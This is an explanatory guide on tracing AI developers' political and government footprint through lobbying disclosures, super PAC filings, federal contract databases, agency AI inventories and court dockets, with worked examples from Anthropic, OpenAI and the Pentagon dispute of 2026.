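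Totals for "AI lobbying" are unreliable because lobbying reports don't give a separate dollar amount for each issue. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025) found that lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first three quarters of 2025, but warned that some of this paid for other work. Its search terms also included "robotics" and "autonomous cars". *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) cites a finding by the campaign group Public Citizen that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025. That shows how widely interest has spread, but a lobbyist who mentioned AI once may count as much as one who worked only on AI.

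Line 18 has a space for each lobbyist's earlier government jobs. Anthropic left it blank in this report because companies normally fill it in only when they first list a person. Its report for the previous quarter shows that one new lobbyist had worked at the White House until January 2025 and another had left a congressional office in January 2026.

The law requires filers to give bill numbers where practicable, but the level of detail varies. Anthropic listed twelve numbered bills in its second-quarter report. OpenAI's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (U.S. Senate, 2026) for the last quarter of 2025 listed only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" under the computer issue code.

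### How to avoid counting money twice

The law firm Skadden explains that a company's own lobbying total must include what it pays outside lobbying firms. Those lobbying firms report the same payments as income, so adding their totals to the company's total would count the money twice.

This seems to have happened in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The article gives Anthropic's spending for the last two quarters of 2025 as $1.18 million and $1.1 million, but Anthropic's own reports, listed on the free site LegiList, give $1.01 million and $840,000.

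The article's overall total seems to contain the same mistake. Anthropic's own reports for 2024 and 2025 add up to $3.85 million. The article says the company had paid two lobbying firms nearly $1 million and a third about $250,000. Adding those fees gives about $5.1 million, the article's figure for Anthropic's spending since 2023. A better total is $4.06 million, which is the $3.85 million plus $210,000 for 2023, when only outside firms were filing.

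*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 23% more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the companies' own reports for that quarter total only $4.42 million. POGO may also have counted outside firms twice. Its growth rate may still be about right, because double counting in both quarters would inflate both totals. Applying that rate to the $4.42 million gives roughly $5.4 million for the third quarter.

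Trade associations create the same problem. A company includes the lobbying part of its membership dues in its total, and the association reports its own spending too.

Counting only one filer can also understate a company's lobbying spending. Fortune (2026) notes that Alphabet files through subsidiaries such as Google and YouTube. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) gives $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* (2026) gives $5.3 million for Alphabet.

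The outside firms' reports are still useful for finding lobbyists' names and the subjects they lobbied on, because a company does not list outside lobbyists on its own LD-2. According to an article on the website of the lobbying firm Mehlman Consulting (2026), Anthropic hired three outside firms in late 2025 and three more in 2026, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to President Trump. Some firms call their client "Anthropic" and others "Anthropic, PBC", so searching for "Anthropic" alone is safest.

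### Lobbying spending since early 2025

These figures come from the companies' own reports, except for OpenAI's in the last three quarters of 2025. The second-quarter figure is inferred from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), which says that OpenAI's second-quarter spending nearly doubled in a year. The upper limits for the third and fourth quarters follow from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), which describes early 2026 as a record for OpenAI.

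| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $360,000 | $560,000 |
| April–June 2025 | $920,000 | just over $600,000 |
| July–September 2025 | $1.01 million | under $1.02 million |
| October–December 2025 | $840,000 | under $1.02 million |
| January–March 2026 | $1.56 million | $1.02 million |
| April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025 and later amended the figure to $920,000, so it is worth checking for newer versions of a report.

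Meta spends far more on lobbying than either developer. It spent $26.29 million in 2025, compared with $4.9 million for Nvidia, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent another $5.9 million in the third quarter.

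Lobbying figures from a single quarter can be misleading. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Nvidia tripled its spending between the second and third quarters of 2025, from $620,000 to $1.9 million. By the second quarter of 2026, its spending had fallen by a third from that peak.

The amounts are very small for companies of this size. At its second-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic needed about 22 minutes to bring in the $1.97 million it spent on lobbying. Cost is therefore unlikely to limit its lobbying, and a rise in spending is better read as a sign that it hired more people.

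### Comparing one report with a company's public positions

The table groups the main items in Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026. The remaining items are health care, the federal budget, government purchasing of AI and a bill on threats to critical infrastructure.

| Subject | Bills and rules named | Anthropic's public position | Left open by the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | MATCH Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act, AI Diffusion Rule | Favours strict limits on selling advanced chips to China | Which of these bills it supports |
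| Military and intelligence | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act, Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, yearly defence and intelligence bills | Refuses to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Whether it wants those limits in law |
| Rules for developers | AI National Security Safeguards Act, plus "Legislation, Regulations and Standards" | Supports safety regulation; opposed a ban on state AI laws in 2025 | What it now wants for state laws |
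| Children | GUARD Act, KIDS Act | Does not allow under-18s to use its chatbot | Whether it accepts the bills' duties |
| Jobs | Workforce Transparency Act, Economy of the Future Commission Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Warns of large job losses | Whether it would accept new reporting duties |
| Energy | None | Wants faster permits for data centres and power | What it asked for |

Guessing the last column from the third would be a mistake, because a company can support a bill's aim and still lobby to weaken the text, and two companies on opposite sides can file identical wording. According to the Washington Examiner, OpenAI and Google pushed for the 2025 ban on state AI laws while Anthropic opposed it. All three could truthfully have reported lobbying on "AI legislation".

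The term "export controls" is also ambiguous. Axios reported that in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic itself, which took its models offline. Anthropic's second-quarter report, unlike its first, lists the Commerce and Treasury departments among the bodies it contacted. The timing suggests a connection, but Anthropic had been lobbying on export controls before June, and the form gives no dates for the contacts.

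A company may also have contacted an agency that its lobbying report doesn't list. Anthropic listed "DOW Procurement, Supply Chain Risk and Acceptable Use Policy" as a subject ("DOW" is the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department), but did not list the department as a body it contacted. The law counts only contacts with Congress and relatively senior officials, and exempts communications with an agency about a court case. Anthropic was in court against the department at the time.

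Some items may also be left over from earlier quarters. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, yet Anthropic still listed it a year later. The entry includes the rule's docket number, BIS-2025-0001. Searching for that number on Regulations.gov brings up the public comments, where companies state their positions. Positions on bills may appear in companies' public letters, testimony to Congress and the sponsors' lists of supporters.

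### What lobbying reports leave out

The form lists an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact and spends at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months. Someone who works 520 hours in a quarter could spend 100 of them lobbying senators and stay off the list, though the company's total should still include their pay for those hours. Under the same test, the form usually doesn't name a chief executive who meets with officials at the White House, or a former official who advises a company on whom to approach but never contacts anyone in government.

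Most companies can also leave out campaigns that urge the public to contact politicians. The law firm Wiley's *Congress Updates LDA Guidance* (2010) explains that such "grassroots" work counts only if the company chooses to calculate its spending under tax rules. Companies mark their choice as Method A, B or C on the form. Method A leaves out both grassroots and state lobbying, according to Wiley's *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes* (2010). Anthropic used this method in the first quarter of 2026. Method C uses the tax definition and covers fewer executive branch officials. Totals under different methods are therefore not strictly comparable.

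Trade associations file lobbying reports in their own names. The Data Center Coalition spent $420,000 on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, up from $123,000 a year earlier, according to Axios, but its report does not show what each member wanted. OpenAI is a partner of another trade association, Chamber of Progress, but a tracker would learn this from the group's website or the press, not from OpenAI's LD-2.

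Grants to universities and think tanks normally don't appear either, even if the research later supports the company's case in Congress. If the money goes through a nonprofit such as the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit's Form 990 may list the recipient.

ProPublica warns that some organisations report totals that are too high because they wrongly include state lobbying or other legal work. A later section covers the official audits of these reports.

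### Who funded the AI super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections, as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) publishes the reports that super PACs file. When a super PAC pays for an advertisement for or against a candidate, it must report the amount, the candidate's name and which side it took.

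*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) used these records to follow two networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, got its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and investors in OpenAI. Public First started months later to oppose it and supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. In June, Bores lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress.

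Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races by 26 October and still had $34 million. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and that most of Leading the Future's had gone to safe seats.

After the vote, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs had lost. Candidates in safe seats rarely lose, so either the super PACs spent heavily on close races in the last week or some seats were less safe than they looked. The FEC's spending records can settle this because they list the date and candidate for each payment.

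Published fundraising totals vary widely:

- Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), from April, says that major technology figures had put more than $190 million into their super PACs.
- Quartz (2026) reported in July that the AI industry had committed at least $265 million through super PACs.
- Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), from September, counts over $180 million from AI developers and a few named individuals, including gifts to groups that hide their donors.

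The latest total is the smallest, so the three totals must cover different donors and groups. "Committed" money may also include unpaid pledges. A tracker who needs one number should choose a list of committees, add up their receipts from the FEC database and publish the list.

### How donors stay hidden until after a vote

The public learns about a super PAC's spending much sooner than about its donors. A super PAC must report large advertising payments within 48 hours, or within 24 hours in the final weeks before an election, but it names its donors only in its regular reports.

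For the election on 3 November 2026, the last regular report before the vote covered donations up to 14 October. The next was due on 3 December, a month after the election. Someone who gave $10 million on 15 October could therefore pay for nearly three weeks of advertising and stay unnamed for 49 days. Primaries have similar gaps. Bores lost his primary in June, and a committee that files monthly would have reported that month's donations on 20 July.

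Some donors never appear in election reports because a super PAC can take money from a nonprofit that does not have to name its own donors. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action in two donations. Earle calls the group a super PAC, which would have had to name Anthropic as a donor, but Sledge describes the recipient as a nonprofit linked to the Public First network. The gifts are known partly because Anthropic announced them.

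According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be used on elections. Outsiders cannot easily check this, and such a condition has limited effect if Public First Action has other donors, because Anthropic's gift can pay for other work and free the other donors' money for campaigns. Earle reports that the group gave $3 million to a committee supporting Bores. Anthropic's $40 million gift is more than five times the total it reported on its own LD-2s from the start of 2024 to June 2026, so a tracker who read only lobbying reports would miss most of its known political spending.

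The final recipients of the money can also be hard to trace. Bot Mutiny cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. If a committee's filing names only such a company, readers can't see which consultants or advertising firms the company paid. A watchdog group alleges that this practice breaks FEC disclosure rules.

Researchers can search the FEC's database by employer to find gifts from a developer's staff. Donors describe their own jobs, and a wealthy executive may write "self-employed" or "retired", so it also helps to search for the main executives and their spouses by name.

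### What state and EU registers add

State registers cover lobbying that a federal report under Method A leaves out, and some of them record whether a company supports or opposes a bill. Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024, makes lobbyists report whether their client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill. California's register shows how much a company spent lobbying the state and which bills it lobbied on, but not its position on them.

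The European Union's Transparency Register lists a company's yearly lobbying costs as a range, the EU legislation it lobbies on, and the associations it belongs to. The European Commission also publishes the dates and subjects of its senior officials' meetings with lobbyists. US LD-2 reports don't include these meeting details, which make it easier to request the right documents under the EU's access rules.

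Such requests can reveal what a company asked for. In June 2023, while OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, was touring the world calling for AI regulation, Time published documents it had obtained from the Commission about the company's lobbying on the EU's AI Act. OpenAI had argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in themselves, which would have exempted them from the law's strictest requirements.

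## Finding government contracts and measuring their real size

Governments buy from AI developers as well as regulating them, and they publish records of many of these purchases. In the United States, it is best to search in this order:

1. Find the names and identifiers under which the developer has registered as a supplier.
2. Search two federal databases, SAM.gov and USAspending, for prime awards, which an agency makes directly to the developer.
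3. Search for subawards, which pass part of a prime award on to another company.
4. Look for sales through resellers and cloud providers.
5. Read the lists that agencies publish of how they use AI.

The first two steps give exact dollar amounts, but they miss much of the use that the last two can reveal.

### Registered names and identifiers

On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC, but doesn't mention xAI. AIQ Phase is almost certainly xAI, because the Pentagon had already announced OpenAI's award in June. AIQ Phase's agreement also has the same value and purpose as the others, and the next number in the series.

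A search for "xAI" would miss this agreement. A search by parent company probably would too, because the *AIQ Phase* page on HigherGov, a commercial site that copies federal contract records, lists the company as its own parent. AIQ Phase registered as a federal supplier in July 2025, the month of the award.

Every registered supplier has a Unique Entity ID, which is safer to search for than a name. The IDs below come from HigherGov's entries *HQ08832590012*, *HQ08832590014* and *HQ08832590015*.

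| Developer | Registered name | Unique Entity ID | Pentagon agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | VMHYEMJA9GF4 | HQ0883-25-9-0012 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | Search by name | HQ0883-25-9-0013 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | SPQZL8XDKGK7 | HQ0883-25-9-0014 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | KY8TXYKMJU95 | HQ0883-25-9-0015 |

Agreement numbers can also help you find agreements that nobody announced. In a number that begins HQ0883-25-9, HQ0883 identifies the office that signed, 25 is the financial year, and 9 marks an unusual type of contract discussed below. The last four digits count upwards, so you can search for the next few numbers in the series. The databases leave out the hyphens.

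### Ceiling, obligation and payment

A contract ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. An obligation is the money it has legally committed so far. A payment, which the databases call an outlay, is money it has handed over.

The four Pentagon agreements each had a ceiling of $200 million, and most headlines used that number. But when it signed, the Pentagon obligated only $1,999,998 to each company, or 1% of the ceiling. Together, the four companies had a legal claim to about $8 million of the combined $800 million ceiling.

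The obligation was public from the first day. Breaking Defense (2025) gave OpenAI's figure, "just under $2 million," in its report on the June announcement. Almost a year later, the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) still used the ceiling, comparing "the $200 million awarded by DOD" with Anthropic's revenue to judge how much the company could lose. The $2 million obligation would have been the better measure of money already committed.

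By 31 March 2026, when the Pentagon last changed the record, the obligation under OpenAI's agreement had risen by only one dollar, to $1,999,999, probably for clerical reasons. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The same record gives $1,999,999 as the agreement's *potential* value, so readers need the original notice to learn that the ceiling was $200 million. They still need the database to find any money added later.

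Neither source shows how much the Pentagon has paid. These are "fixed amount" agreements, which typically pay a set sum when the developer reaches a milestone, so some of the $2 million may still be unpaid.

A low obligation doesn't necessarily mean a project has failed. The agreements are for prototypes, and if a prototype succeeds, the law lets the Pentagon award a much larger production contract without a new competition. That contract would have its own number, so anyone tracking only the original record would miss it.

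The gap between ceilings and obligations has widened across the government. The think tank Brookings found that agencies had obligated $261 million for AI in 2022, out of potential awards of $355 million. By 2024 the figures were $675 million and $4.6 billion, and in 2026 they were $7.2 billion and $91.8 billion. As a share of potential awards, obligations fell from 74% to 15% and then 8%. This may be partly because many of the newer contracts have only just started, but announced values have become a much worse guide to what suppliers will receive.

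### When the Pentagon's figures appear

Every working day, the Pentagon announces awards of $7.5 million or more, so the public could read about these four agreements immediately. Defence records appear in the database after a 90-day delay. That delay ended in mid-September 2025 for OpenAI's agreement, which was signed on 16 June, and in mid-October for the other three.

The delay also applies to later changes, which are rarely announced. OpenAI's agreement was originally due to end on 15 June 2026. If the Pentagon signed the extension on 31 March, the public record would not have shown it until 29 June, so the agreement would have looked expired for two weeks.

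### Why USAspending misses the most important contracts

In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find only one contract with Anthropic on USAspending, an $18,960 award from the State Department. The Pentagon agreement was missing because it is an other transaction agreement (OTA), a contract outside the government's normal purchasing rules. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) explains that officials write the terms of each OTA themselves instead of using standard ones, which may attract companies that would otherwise avoid military work. (GAO is the US Congress's audit office.)

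The law on spending data doesn't mention OTAs, and the Treasury, which runs USAspending, believes agencies should not report them there. Arkin (2026), in *Federal Information Transparency*, told senators that $77.5 billion of OTAs the Pentagon had reported on SAM.gov over five years did not appear on USAspending. SAM.gov is therefore the more important of the two databases for tracking AI developers.

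The database became slightly harder to use in February 2026, when the government closed the old public search page. *Contract Awards in SAM.gov* explains that readers now need an account, though anyone can open one. The database covers unclassified contracts above the "micro-purchase threshold", normally $15,000, which the State Department's $18,960 award only just exceeded.

Public contract records omit classified contracts, which may be the largest. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon had reportedly agreed by 1 May 2026 to use models from xAI, Google and six other companies in classified systems. A tracker can learn of such deals from the press, but the unclassified total may still understate a developer's military revenue.

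### A contract that nobody announced

In October 2025, OpenAI won a $3.5 million agreement with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch. This was below the $7.5 million threshold at which the Pentagon announces awards. According to HigherGov, Cyber Command obligated the full amount at once, which was 75% more than the money committed under OpenAI's "$200 million" agreement.

With the 90-day delay, the record should have become public in mid-January 2026. The independent journalist Jack Poulson wrote about it at least nine weeks later, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency*. The only earlier discussion he could find was a LinkedIn post by a company that analyses government purchasing.

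Poulson points out that the agreement was active on 2 March, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use its services. Paul Nakasone, a former head of Cyber Command and the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board.

The record establishes that OpenAI had a paying customer in cyberwarfare that few people knew about, but it does not show that OpenAI's announcement was false. Cyber Command and the NSA have shared a leader, but they are separate organisations. The description is only "AI platform training", and the product code, U012, is for courses in information technology, so Cyber Command may simply have paid OpenAI to teach its staff to use AI tools.

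### Subcontracts, resellers and cloud providers

Many agencies get AI models through a company other than the developer. The State Department's internal chatbot, StateChat, used Claude and ran on software from Palantir, a data analysis company, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. Thousands of staff used StateChat, so the $18,960 contract was a poor measure of the department's use of Claude. The Pentagon also got Claude through Palantir. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the Pentagon used Claude this way in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

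A subaward search often finds no record of such arrangements, even though contractors must report their larger subcontracts. Contractors do not have to report a supply deal that serves many of their customers at once, as a software licence often does, and many fail to report subcontracts that they should.

Some subawards are also fake. Poulson reports that two $1 subawards to OpenAI, which security researcher Ronald Lovelace had planted to expose a weakness, were still in the official databases. Before relying on a subaward, it is worth checking that the prime contract exists and that the work it describes makes sense.

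Sales through resellers are easier to trace, but the records list the reseller as the supplier. According to a purchase guide from the reseller Carahsoft, its contract was the only one through which agencies could buy Claude for $1. Those sales would not appear in a search for Anthropic as the supplier, but they might appear in a search for Carahsoft as the supplier with "Claude" or "Anthropic" as a keyword, if the official who entered the purchase named the product.

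Cloud purchases are even harder to trace. An agency that already rents computers from Amazon can use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and pay for it on the same bill, and the contract record shows only the total for cloud services.

### Near-free offers

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to federal agencies for $1, Google for 47 cents, xAI for 42 cents and Meta for free (Fortune, 2025). Purchases this small are far below the micro-purchase threshold, so they don't have to appear on SAM.gov.

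The number of users can still be very large. OpenAI says more than a million government employees have access to ChatGPT through its agreements. At $20 a month, a common price for an individual chatbot subscription, a million subscriptions would cost $240 million a year. Some of those employees may have gained access outside the $1 offer, and some may not use it, but spending records would still greatly understate ChatGPT's reach.

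That may soon change. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates prices for the whole government, announced a new deal under which agencies pay OpenAI a discounted rate for what they use. Recorded spending on ChatGPT could therefore jump in 2027 even if nobody uses it more, so a jump would not by itself show that use had grown.

### Agencies' lists of AI uses

Most federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, and these lists sometimes name a model that no contract record mentions. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs listed a cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI that used Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Someone searching contract records for this use of Claude would have had to know about Andesite already.

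The combined inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, about twice as many as in 2024, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Claude appears 25 times and Microsoft's Copilot 102 times. These figures count projects rather than users, so a pilot with ten users counts the same as a chatbot for a whole department.

The counts are also too low. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, other agencies can leave out national security uses, and some entries do not name the model. FedScoop found that the Treasury had not listed Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using Anthropic's products to write code. An entry is good evidence that an agency used or planned to use a model, but an agency that does not list a model may still be using it.

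### Searching outside the United States

Britain publishes contract notices on two free sites, Find a Tender and Contracts Finder, and the European Union publishes notices for larger contracts on Tenders Electronic Daily. British government departments also publish their payments above £25,000 every month, whereas US records on OTAs don't show payments. The recipient may be a reseller, so the advice about Carahsoft applies there too.

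Free services may not appear in these registers, as an early British case shows. In February 2016, Google DeepMind announced that it was working with the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, on an app to help staff detect acute kidney injury. That April, New Scientist revealed the data-sharing agreement behind the project. It gave DeepMind access to records, including five years of past data, for all 1.6 million people the hospitals treated each year, not just those with kidney problems.

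Under a later contract, the Royal Free's hospitals paid nothing for DeepMind's app unless they needed more than £15,000 of support a month. A search for large payments to DeepMind would have missed the project. The important information was in the terms of the agreement. When a register omits such terms, the usual way to ask for them is a freedom-of-information request. In 2017, Britain's data protection regulator found that the Royal Free had broken the law in how it shared patient records with DeepMind.

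### Claude before and after the supply-chain designation

Before the dispute of early 2026, the public records contained about $2.02 million of direct federal awards to Anthropic, made up of the Pentagon's obligation and the State Department's small contract. Federal use of Claude was much wider than these two awards. Besides the State Department, the Treasury and Veterans Affairs, FedScoop found Claude in the inventories of NASA and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). NASA used it for two chatbots, and OPM was testing it for drafting and summaries. The health department had taken the $1 offer.

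On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to lift its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. GSA removed Anthropic from its list of approved suppliers the same day. In early March, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), this label is typically reserved for companies from countries the US considers adversaries.

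The quickest change in the public records was in OPM's inventory, which included Claude in the 30 January version but not in the 4 March version. The later version also added entries for xAI's Grok and OpenAI's Codex. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that both projects were already under way, so the new entries don't show that OPM replaced Claude with them. Comparing two versions of a list shows what changed and roughly when, but not why. Saving a copy of each version helps, because agencies may overwrite the old one.

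GSA restored Anthropic to its supplier list after a judge in one of the company's two lawsuits temporarily blocked the order on 26 March. But Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said in September that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk still applied (FedScoop, *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*, 2026). An appeals court left the designation in place later that month (Croxton, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, 2026).

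It is much less clear how many civilian agencies went back to Claude. GSA's list shows only which products agencies may buy. The combined inventory, last updated on 14 April, still includes the 25 uses of Claude, but it covers 2025, so it doesn't show whether any of them continued after the order. The 2026 inventories will be better evidence.

Two other records are worth watching. Carahsoft's $1 offer for Claude was due to expire on 30 September 2026, so unless GSA has renewed it, agencies that return to Claude will probably pay prices high enough to appear on SAM.gov. If the Pentagon has cancelled its 2025 agreement with Anthropic and taken back unspent money, the database should show a change with a negative amount. HigherGov lists the agreement as open until July 2027, but its entry last changed in August 2025, six months before the order.

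## Using court documents

Claude disappeared from the Office of Personnel Management's AI inventories between 30 January and 4 March 2026, but the inventories did not show exactly when the agency stopped using it or why. The agency blocked Claude on 27 February to comply with an order President Trump issued that day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

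This detail is public because Anthropic sued. In discovery, each side of a lawsuit must give the other relevant internal documents and testimony, including material that regular filings don't require. Most of this material stays with the lawyers, and outsiders see only what someone files with the court or presents at trial.

### Following a case on PACER and CourtListener

PACER, the federal courts' records system, charges 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents, and waives the bill for anyone whose charges total $30 or less in a quarter. Judges' opinions are free. CourtListener, run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, has free copies of many of the same documents. Most come from PACER users who have installed RECAP, a browser extension that uploads a copy of whatever they buy. It makes sense to check CourtListener first and pay PACER only for what is missing.

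Searching by case number is more reliable than searching by name. Anthropic's case against the Department of War is 3:26-cv-01996-RFL. The 3 stands for the court's San Francisco division, 26 for the year, "cv" for civil, 01996 for the case's place in that year's sequence, and RFL for Judge Rita F. Lin. Anthropic has a second case with almost the same name in the federal appeals court in Washington (26-1049), and the government's appeal in the first case has a third number (26-2011).

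Each paper on a docket has an entry number, and each attachment has a second number. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) is entry 1. Entry 6, a request for emergency relief, has 34 attachments. Lawyers would cite the fifth, a declaration by Krishna Rao, the company's finance chief, as "Dkt. 6-5". When a judge cites "Dkt. No. 166-3 ¶ 6", a reader can open the third attachment to entry 166 and check paragraph 6.

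The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* summarises the case and copies its docket, with links to every free document, including all 34 attachments to entry 6. The copy dates from 29 October, so CourtListener is better for newer entries.

Even routine entries can be useful. In entry 3, a disclosure statement, Anthropic named Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates. Federal rules require a company to name any publicly traded company that owns 10% or more of its shares, but the local court also asks about other financial interests. Being named therefore suggests that a company has a large stake but does not prove it.

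CourtListener sends free email alerts about new entries. Most papers appear on the day the lawyers file them. For example, Rao's declaration was public on 9 March, the day Anthropic sued. PACER normally withholds hearing transcripts for 90 days after the court reporter files them, and until then journalists' accounts are the main source. Lawfare covered the July hearing live and linked to five questions that Judge Lin had sent the lawyers beforehand. Such questions suggest which points the judge finds difficult. GovInfo, a government site, also provides many of the court's orders for free, including minor ones such as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs* (2026).

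PACER does not cover state courts, which have their own systems. Elon Musk's first lawsuit against OpenAI, in February 2024, was filed in a California state court, so a PACER search would have missed it.

### Ranking the papers by weight

The table lists the kinds of court documents from weakest to strongest. The examples come from Anthropic's case, except for the fourth, because Judge Lin decided that case on written filings without hearing witnesses.

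| Paper | What stands behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allegation in a complaint | Lawyers need some basis for it, but nobody has tested it | The government's actions put "hundreds of millions of dollars" of revenue at risk |
| Lawyer's brief | Argument, usually with references to evidence | The government's repeated references to trouble with Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) |
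| Declaration | A named person's oath, often on a text that lawyers helped to write | Rao's figures for Anthropic's revenue |
| Testimony under cross-examination | An oath, plus hostile questions | Ilya Sutskever's answers about the dismissal of Sam Altman, in *Musk v. OpenAI* |
| Internal document in evidence | Somebody wrote it for colleagues, often before any lawsuit | A State Department instruction to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP" |
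| Finding by a judge or jury | A decision after hearing both sides, which a higher court may reverse | The government unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism |

The CDC example shows why readers need to check a brief against the evidence it cites. Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts in 2025 because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or was unhappy with how Anthropic solved the problem.

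The ranking also depends on the question. An email from 2017 is usually better evidence of what its writer wanted in 2017 than the same person's testimony nine years later. A declaration by a company's finance chief is fairly strong evidence of past sales, which the finance chief can look up, but much weaker evidence of future sales.

Rao's declaration contains both past revenue figures and a prediction that the government's actions could cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Judge Lin repeated the prediction as something Anthropic "fears", so it would be wrong to report that a court found such a loss. Anthropic's later sales don't refute the prediction, because the judge blocked the government's actions 17 days after Rao made it.

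"Undisputed" also needs careful reading, since it means that the other side did not contest a fact with evidence, sometimes because the fact did not matter to its case. Judge Lin treated it as undisputed that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The ban is only a contract term, and Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts. The Claude Gov models for national security users record risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores either.

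These facts come mainly from Anthropic's own declarations. The company had a reason to stress how little control it has, since the government had accused it of being able to sabotage its models. But the government offered no contrary evidence and dropped the claim that Anthropic had a back door. The admission is also more believable because it is awkward for a company that presents those two limits as essential.

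A judge's finding may not be final. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington ruled that the defence secretary had acted reasonably and had not violated Anthropic's rights, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). A tracker should therefore describe the retaliation finding as one court's conclusion. The State Department's message is evidence of what happened there, whichever court's conclusion stands.

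### The $5 billion declaration

The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reprints much of Rao's declaration of 9 March 2026. In it, Rao swore that Anthropic had earned revenue "exceeding $5 billion to date" since it began selling products. A few days earlier, the company had claimed a run rate of $19 billion.

The next day Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, attacked Anthropic's figures in *The Beginning Of History*. flyingpenguin's blog post *Where's Ed* reports that Zitron collected ten run-rate figures from January 2025 to March 2026 and divided each by twelve to estimate monthly sales, which added up to about $6.66 billion. Assuming the sworn sales figure was only a little over $5 billion, flyingpenguin concluded that Anthropic had overstated its run rates by about 25% to 35%.

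Nobody outside the company could check this against audited accounts until Anthropic published its prospectus 231 days after the declaration. The prospectus shows revenue of about $5.03 billion from 2023 to 2025. Unaudited revenue for the first quarter of 2026 was another $4.7 billion.

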